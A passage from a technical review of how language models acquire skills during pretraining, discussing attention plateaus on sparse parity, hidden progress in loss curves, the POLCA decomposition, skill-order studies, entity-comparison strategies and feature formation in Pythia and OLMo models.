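where a_ij is the attention from position i to position j. The result is the share of all attention that goes to the right places. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and it was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly fell. Attention was therefore improving unseen in this task, which is what the Pythia experiment leaves open.

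To test whether attention was slowing learning, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct pairs by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the model learn sooner, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 delayed it. They also trained new models with some weights fixed at their values from a finished run. Fixing the weights that determine attention removed the plateau, but fixing only the neuron layers or only the embeddings did not. This comparison gives stronger evidence for attention's role than patching alone, because it tests whether other finished parts would have helped as much.

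Their main model uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one. They left it out because the softmax itself can slow learning. The plateau was longer when they included it.

Baherwani and colleagues keep the softmax and add c·A to the scores before applying it, where c is a constant and A is the grid of relevant bits. Adding c to a score multiplies that position's weight relative to the others by e^c, so the two methods are similar. If all 16 scores are otherwise equal, setting c to 3 raises the combined weight on the three relevant bits from 19 to 82 per cent.

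With this help, the transformer learned the parities smoothly and almost immediately. When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but training with the added scores finished in under 1,000. So the remaining calculation was easy once the heads attended to the right bits.

A second task gave a similar result. Each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before, and the model has to work out from the earlier rows which of 256 rules applies. The required attention pattern is simple, but the model takes longer to find it when the rows are longer. With rows of 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added the right pattern to the attention scores, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

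### Partial solutions and repeated outputs

The models that Gopalani and Hu trained often learned part of the task during the plateau. In the summing task, they could already repeat the first number. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, they learned the leading digit of the total first, even though they wrote it last. This agrees with the addition experiments in the previous section. In a list-reordering task, they output the right items but in the wrong order.

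The outputs were also very repetitive: within about 50 steps of training on sums, around 80 per cent of them were the same as the next one. Internally, the lists of numbers representing different output positions pointed in almost the same direction. Gopalani and Hu measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles. Excluding the first position, which the model could already predict, the average similarity rose to about 0.95.

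Poor attention would explain both effects. If every position receives nearly the same mixture of the input, the model has little basis for giving different answers. Consistent with this, the similarity appeared only after the attention layer, and strengthening the right attention reduced both effects. Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention learns so slowly, but they found that repetitive sequences are easy to learn. When the task was just to repeat the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

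They looked for the same signs in language models by having early checkpoints generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. In Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

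These checks show that language models also pass through a repetitive stage, but they don't link it to a plateau in any particular skill. A model that has learned only which tokens are common tends to give the same answer everywhere, and the loss normally falls quickly while it learns this. The stage was largely over by step 600 in OLMo-2, whereas many of the single-task jumps in Pythia come much later. Measuring the similarity on the four prompts just before each jump would be a more relevant test.

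### Progress that a probability curve can hide

Baherwani argues in a blog post that the jumps aren't an artefact of a threshold, because probability is a continuous measure. That answers the objection about accuracy, but a continuous curve can still hide progress. On an axis from 0 to 1, a hundredfold rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 looks flat. Baherwani and colleagues report probabilities rather than log-probabilities, so their curves can't show whether this happened.

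| Probability of the right token | Loss on it (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |

Suppose the probability in one run is 0.02 at the last checkpoint before the jump and 0.6 at the next. On an ordinary plot, nearly all the improvement comes between those checkpoints. Measured by loss, 69 per cent of the improvement came earlier, so the jump wouldn't contain most of the gain and wouldn't count as a transition. The change would still be fast, since a drop of 3.4 nats within 1,000 steps is large, but a logarithmic plot could make it look much less like parity.

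Other evidence suggests that copying can improve abruptly even on a measure that reflects partial progress. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tracked both accuracy and the average rank of the correct token in one GPT-2 model. Rank improves if the correct token moves from last place to second, even though accuracy stays at zero. Both changed abruptly at around the same time, with accuracy slightly later. The test and model were different, so this result can't replace log-probabilities for the four prompts.

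The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also limits the result. Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps and tested them on the tasks every ten steps, often enough to show the shape of a jump. They used these tests mainly to see whether first training briefly on artificial data changed when skills appeared.

Artificial data made in-context repetition appear earlier, but did not consistently do the same for pattern completion. The data were either strings of matching brackets or patterns generated by simple local rules. With only four seeds, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. None of the models learned string repetition within the 5,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues suspect this is because the text differed from Pythia's original training data.

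### What a single prompt measures

With a single prompt, each result depends on one example. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different examples of string repetition at different steps. They suggest that a model may learn the copying method once but learn separately for different texts when to use it.

To test this, they compared the 16 heads selected for different examples in the 410-million-parameter models. On average, pairs of examples shared 6 of the 16 heads, an overlap nearly five times what random selection would produce. Examples shared 10 heads in the most consistent model and only 2 in the least consistent. This supports a partly shared mechanism in most of the models, but the heads don't fully explain when each example becomes solvable.

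The comparison leaves out three of the ten models because each failed on at least one of the examples. All ten had passed the original prompt, so success on one prompt doesn't mean that a model can repeat strings reliably. Unstable training doesn't seem to explain the three failures. Van der Wal and colleagues found loss spikes only in seeds 3 and 4, and seed 4 is among the seven that passed.

A model can also fail the test while favouring the correct name over the wrong one. After "John gave a drink to", for example, a model might give "the" a probability of 0.30, "Mary" 0.20 and "John" 0.05. This model would fail, although it gives "Mary" four times the probability of "John". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared only the two names, using the difference between their logits averaged over 70 sentences. By this measure,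 all the Pythia models except the 70-million-parameter one reached similar performance by the end of training, including the one with 160 million parameters. Many of the failures on the single prompt could therefore be models that favour the correct name over the wrong one but predict some other word.

Requiring the right token to rank first can also turn a small difference into a large delay. Suppose the right token's logit is 0.5 below its main competitor's in one run and 1.0 below in another, and both gaps close by 0.1 every thousand steps. The first model passes after 5,000 steps and the second after 10,000. This could explain some of the variation in dates where the change is more gradual, but it can't explain a probability that rises from near zero to 0.6 within 1,000 steps.

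### Why seeds agree about induction heads but not about tasks

Copying a string appears at very different times, even though induction heads form at about the same token count in all the Pythia models that researchers have examined. Differences among the four tasks partly explain this. Completing "atten" with "tion" is closest to what an induction head does, and even small models learned it early. Repeating a string to its end apparently requires something more, perhaps other heads, stronger attention, or a stronger preference for copying over predictions from ordinary text.

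Previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, also develop at a similar time in different seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000 in all of them, slightly earlier in larger models. The timing was more consistent across seeds than the position of the heads.

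That agreement may be less exact than it looks. Trott used 16 checkpoints, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so seeds could differ by several hundred steps without it showing. In the GPT-2 runs with repeated seeds, the standard deviation in when induction heads formed was up to 16 per cent. At step 1,000, that would be 160 steps, too few for Pythia's checkpoints to reveal. At step 50,000, it would be 8,000 steps, or eight checkpoints. The same relative variation could therefore look like near-perfect agreement early in training and wide disagreement later. It can't explain why some models never learn a task at all. Those models must differ in some more lasting way.

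A researcher could measure the early variation by repeating the 14-million-parameter run with frequent checkpoints from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using more seeds. The existing runs suggest that seeds agree most around the time induction heads form. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions between seeds on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended.

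## Abrupt changes that the average loss does not show

Baherwani and colleagues chose four prompts and found sudden jumps on them. A model could learn other skills just as suddenly without anyone noticing, because a single skill has little effect on the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 3 nats. The average then falls by only 0.0003 nats, even if the model learns the skill in one update.

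The formation of induction heads does show as a bump in the total loss, because copying is so common. A thousand rare skills would also be visible if the model learned them all at once, since a thousand drops of 0.0003 nats add up to 0.3 nats. The average stays smooth only if the drops are small and come at different times.

### Many parities in one network

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete skills, which they called quanta, roughly in order of how much each one lowers the loss. To illustrate this, they trained a network on many sparse parities at once, with extra input bits that indicated which parity to compute for each example. Some parities appeared far more often than others. The loss on each parity stayed flat and then dropped, as it does when a network learns only one, but the total loss fell smoothly.

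A simplified version shows why. Suppose the i-th most common parity makes up a share of the examples proportional to 1/i², and the network learns a parity once it has seen a fixed number of examples of it. The tenth parity then takes 100 times as long to learn as the first.

| Parities learned | Training time (first parity = 1) | Share of the loss removed by the latest | Share of the loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
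| 1 | 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

Between the tenth parity and the hundredth, training time grows a hundredfold and the remaining loss shrinks about tenfold. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve is close to a straight line. The steps in it also become harder to see as training continues, because they shrink from nearly 10 per cent of the remaining loss for the tenth parity to about 1 per cent for the hundredth.

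A smooth loss curve doesn't show that a language model learns in steps, because a thousand gradual improvements could add up to the same curve. To find out, researchers have to separate the model's skills, which is harder in text than in a collection of parities. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that researchers have to look for quanta after training, and that what they find often doesn't match any skill a person would recognise. They also object that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although one skill may build on another.

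Even a single token can depend on several skills, which makes its loss curve a sum of steps. Michaud and colleagues called such tokens polygenic. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for decomposing these curves.

### Splitting the loss by direction

A model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. The method, called POLCA, divides each change in a token's loss among different directions of movement:

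1. At regular intervals, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply. Each new direction must be at right angles to the ones they already have.
2. For each token and direction, they estimate how much the movement along that direction changed the token's loss.
3. They add up these changes over training, which gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction.
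4. They drop directions along which the average loss rises overall. For each remaining direction, they also drop the tokens whose loss rises along it.
5. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves, one direction at a time.

The estimate in the second step is approximately

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\;\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where b is the direction, L(x; θ) is the loss on token x with weights θ, and t and t + 1 are successive checkpoints. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. If the slope is −2 nats per unit and the weights move 0.05 units, the direction accounts for a fall of 0.1 nats. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature, but it makes little difference to the results.

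They first tested the method on a task whose skills they knew in advance. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps. These digits differ in their position in the answer and in whether a carry from the column to the right affects them. Clustering the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position but not by carry.

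The next table compares ways of splitting the loss. The middle column gives the highest share of carries in any cluster. The last column gives the share of clusters whose average break came after step 1,000, by which time the ordinary loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a late break |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
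| Split by random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Split by sharply curved directions, found from checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

In random sums, the tens digit receives a carry 45 per cent of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5 per cent, so a cluster with 51 per cent carries is hardly better than an arbitrary group of these digits. POLCA's best cluster is much better, although it is the best of many and Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned the clustering on this task.

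In the control, random directions also separate the carries well, so that result doesn't depend on a special choice of direction. The late breaks, however, almost disappear. Sharply curved directions may capture late learning that random ones miss. But the slope of the loss also changes quickly as the weights move along a sharply curved direction, which makes a bend in the curve more likely anyway. Shuffling the checkpoints can't show which explanation is right, because the shuffled version still uses sharply curved directions from late in training.

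The measure of a late break is also weak evidence that the change was sudden. It uses Chen and colleagues' formula, which returns a date for any curve, even a gradual one. A sharp fall along one direction may also have no effect on the model's predictions if a rise along another cancels it. A more direct test would be to take a checkpoint from before the break, move its weights only along the direction associated with carrying, and check whether the model gets better at sums that involve a carry.

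Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and measured the loss on 12,600 tokens every 200 steps. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical pattern. A cluster had such a pattern if one or two parts of speech made up 70 per cent of it at the token's own position or at one of the three positions before it. They then refined the labels by hand.

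One cluster contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for one group of phrases and rose for another, which an average over both would partly hide. One group contained phrases that rename a noun (such as "the capital of France" after "Paris"), and the other contained similar phrases in lists. Some of the loss curves along these directions changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Clusters based on the ordinary loss showed breaks only very early in training.

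The grammatical clusters are less convincing than the carries because nobody knew beforehand which skills the method should find. The comparison with random directions used the arithmetic model, so it doesn't show how many simple patterns random directions would find in Wikipedia text. Applying the method to large models would be difficult, since it needs closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

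### The order in which skills pass a threshold

Another approach is to define many skills in advance and test each separately. Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 that combine simple ones. A simple task might be to copy a string, turn "run" into "running", name a country's capital, or work out 3 + 4 and multiply by 2. A combined task might be to turn "run" into "RUNNING", or to translate a French word into English and put it in capitals.

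Liu and colleagues scored the tasks by exact match in ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: four Pythia models, four OLMo models, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. They dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold. For each pair of models, they calculated the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models acquired the skills. The correlation is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

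| How a skill is dated | Average over pairs of models | Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| First above 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| First above 80% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| First reaches half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| First reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With fixed thresholds, models learned the tasks in a similar order even when trained on different data. Copying came first, then simple string changes, then changes to word forms. Translation and other tasks that need knowledge came later, and harder reasoning later still. Combined tasks usually came no earlier than their parts (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases the combined task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both.

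Some tasks have only 10 or 12 questions, so a model could pass an 80 per cent threshold early by luck. A model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, for example, gets at least nine out of ten right about 15 per cent of the time. Requiring three passing checkpoints in a row makes this less likely. Lucky passes don't explain the agreement, because it hardly changes under this stricter rule.

The much lower agreement with relative thresholds is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task in any useful sense. That is reasonable, but when a skill crosses a fixed threshold depends partly on its final score. Suppose accuracy rises steadily over a run from 0 to 90 per cent on one task and from 0 to 60 per cent on another. The first passes 50 per cent after 56 per cent of the run and the second after 83 per cent.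 With a threshold of half the final score, both skills emerge at the midpoint. Some of the agreement under fixed thresholds could therefore mean only that the same tasks are difficult for different models. Liu and colleagues also gave the same final rank to every task that a model never learned, which increases agreement between models that fail at the same tasks.

The study measures order and makes no claim about how sudden the gains were. Its checkpoints couldn't show that anyway. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model and put the spacing at roughly 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. (Twenty checkpoints spread over the first trillion tokens, which is the range for the longer runs, would be about 50 billion tokens apart.)

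They also tested whether a model's internal states can show how it learned a skill. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state just before its answer over the prompts it answered correctly (for OLMo-2 13B, they used the outputs of selected attention heads instead). They then predicted the accuracy curve of a combined task from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar internal states. Across nine models, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, and the average error from 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

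For OLMo-2 7B, one of the best predictions was for translating French into English in capital letters, with an R² of 0.99, but the R² for the same task from English into French was only 0.51. When Liu and colleagues left the other combined tasks out of the prediction, the error grew by an average of 13.5 points, so the curves of simple tasks alone predicted the level of accuracy poorly.

This R² is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape but the wrong height can still score well. Most of the curves rise during training, so even the average of the other tasks' curves might correlate quite strongly with the curve being predicted. The method also needs the other tasks' scores at each step it predicts, so it fills in a missing curve rather than forecasting one. Because Liu and colleagues smoothed the curves first, a good prediction doesn't show whether the original curve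 had a jump.

### A change of strategy behind a poor score

Accuracy can also hide a change in how a model chooses its answers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model might choose the country it has seen more often, always choose the one in a particular position, or compare their areas. To tell these strategies apart, they asked each question in both orders and fitted a regression that predicts the model's choices from three factors: how often each name had appeared in training so far, its position in the question, and the true areas. They measured each factor's importance by how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices without it.

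They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of comparison sentences, using three seeds for each mixture.

| Share of comparison sentences | What best predicted the model's choices |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the true areas |
| 1% | Frequency, then the true areas |

The frequency strategy peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000 in every case. Chan and colleagues weakened it by choosing text that mentions all countries about equally often, and the model then learned the correct comparison sooner. This is good evidence that the data shape the sequence, although selecting such text also changes its subject matter. In a separate run, they kept 20 per cent of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences. The true areas came to predict the model's comparisons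 about as well for these pairs as for the others, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

The same order appears in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text. The model with 1 billion parameters got 67 per cent of the country comparisons right after 5 billion tokens but only 44 per cent after 693 billion, because it had switched from choosing the more familiar name to choosing by position rather than lost a skill. Choosing the familiar name works fairly well because larger countries tend to appear more often in text, whereas choosing by position gives 50 per cent when every question appears in both orders. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never progressed beyond choosing by position, while those with 13 and 32 billion eventually learned to compare areas.

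The changes between these distinct phases need not be abrupt. Chan and colleagues name each phase after the most important predictor, so the name changes at a single checkpoint even if one predictor slowly overtakes another. In the small models with 0.1 per cent comparison sentences, the importance of the true areas rose steadily from about step 2,500. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 60 per cent at 202 billion tokens to 69, 73, 78 and 82 per cent at the next four checkpoints, the last of which was at 697 billion tokens. Most of the eventual gain came in about a tenth of the run, but the increase looks more gradual than abrupt.

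Hand-picking the predictors could also create phases that don't exist, so Chan and colleagues checked the position strategy against the raw answers. When the regression indicated that the 32-billion-parameter model was choosing by position on questions about birth years, it picked the second name in both orders for 72.5 per cent of the pairs.

### Features across checkpoints

Researchers can also look for changes inside a model without choosing the skills or strategies in advance. A sparse dictionary approximates a model's internal state as the sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or texts about computers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that dictionaries fitted with different seeds contain partly different features, so it is hard to follow a feature through training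 when each checkpoint has its own dictionary.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this problem by fitting one dictionary, called a crosscoder, to 32 checkpoints at once. It approximates the internal state at checkpoint θ by

$$\hat a^{\theta}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\theta}+b^{\theta}$$

Here f_i(x) is how strongly feature i responds to token x, which is the same for all checkpoints. The direction d_i can differ at every checkpoint, and its length measures how strong the feature is at that point in training. (The last term is a constant for each checkpoint.)

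They applied this to a middle layer of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed before training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, but they varied widely in how quickly they reached full strength, so gradual and abrupt changes occurred at the same time. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in timing.

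The date of step 1,000 is uncertain because it is the first checkpoint after the gap in Pythia's schedule. Features that formed at different times within the gap would appear to start together. The fitting procedure can also exaggerate abruptness. It penalises the use of many features, which pushes weak ones towards zero, so a feature that strengthens gradually could stay near zero until it is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. Ge and colleagues used linear probes to check that a feature's length reflects its strength. This is a suitable check, but it could rule out false jumps only if it worked for features that are still weak.

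Features also form at different times from heads. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features associated with induction mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after Pythia's induction heads formed. Perhaps the heads supply a general copying mechanism early, and the model later learns when to use it in particular kinds of text, much as Baherwani and colleagues suggested for string repetition.

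Features can change without the model gaining a new skill. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features in Pythia kept developing after accuracy had levelled off, going from detecting particular tokens to detecting broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. An abrupt change in a feature therefore does not by itself show that the model's abilities changed abruptly.

### Features that form before the loss moves

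In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite case, in which useful features form while the loss is still flat. They trained transformers on ten problems with known step-by-step solutions, including binary addition, searching a network of connected points, and finding the run of numbers with the largest sum. Because they knew the solutions, they could list the intermediate results a model might need and train linear probes to look for them.

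In binary addition, one such result is the carry into each column. The probes could detect carries in the early columns before the loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call such features "quiet features". They found them both within single training runs and by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. They applied the same probes to models with random weights as a baseline.

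Addition is a particularly close match to sparse parity because each bit of the answer is the parity of three bits, one from each number plus the carry. This would explain why learning the carry alone doesn't lower the loss. The change was less extreme in multiplication and one kind of network search, where the loss fell gradually before it dropped quickly.

Naidu and colleagues tested whether the models use these features by removing the direction that a probe reads from the model's internal state. They then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random direction. The table gives the difference in percentage points for binary addition.

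| Length of the numbers | Carry removed | Bit from the first number removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32 bits | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64 bits | −75.1 | −6.4 |

The models clearly depended on the carry. The results for the bit from the first number were much less consistent, and at 16 bits the model apparently didn't use the information the probe found.

Like disabling heads in a finished model, these removals don't show whether forming the feature caused the earlier drop in loss. This matters because many quiet features became harder for the probes to read after the transition. Naidu and colleagues suggest that models given more computing power may learn another way to represent the same information. Removing the carry direction throughout the plateau, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention in BERT, would show whether the loss drops later or not at all.
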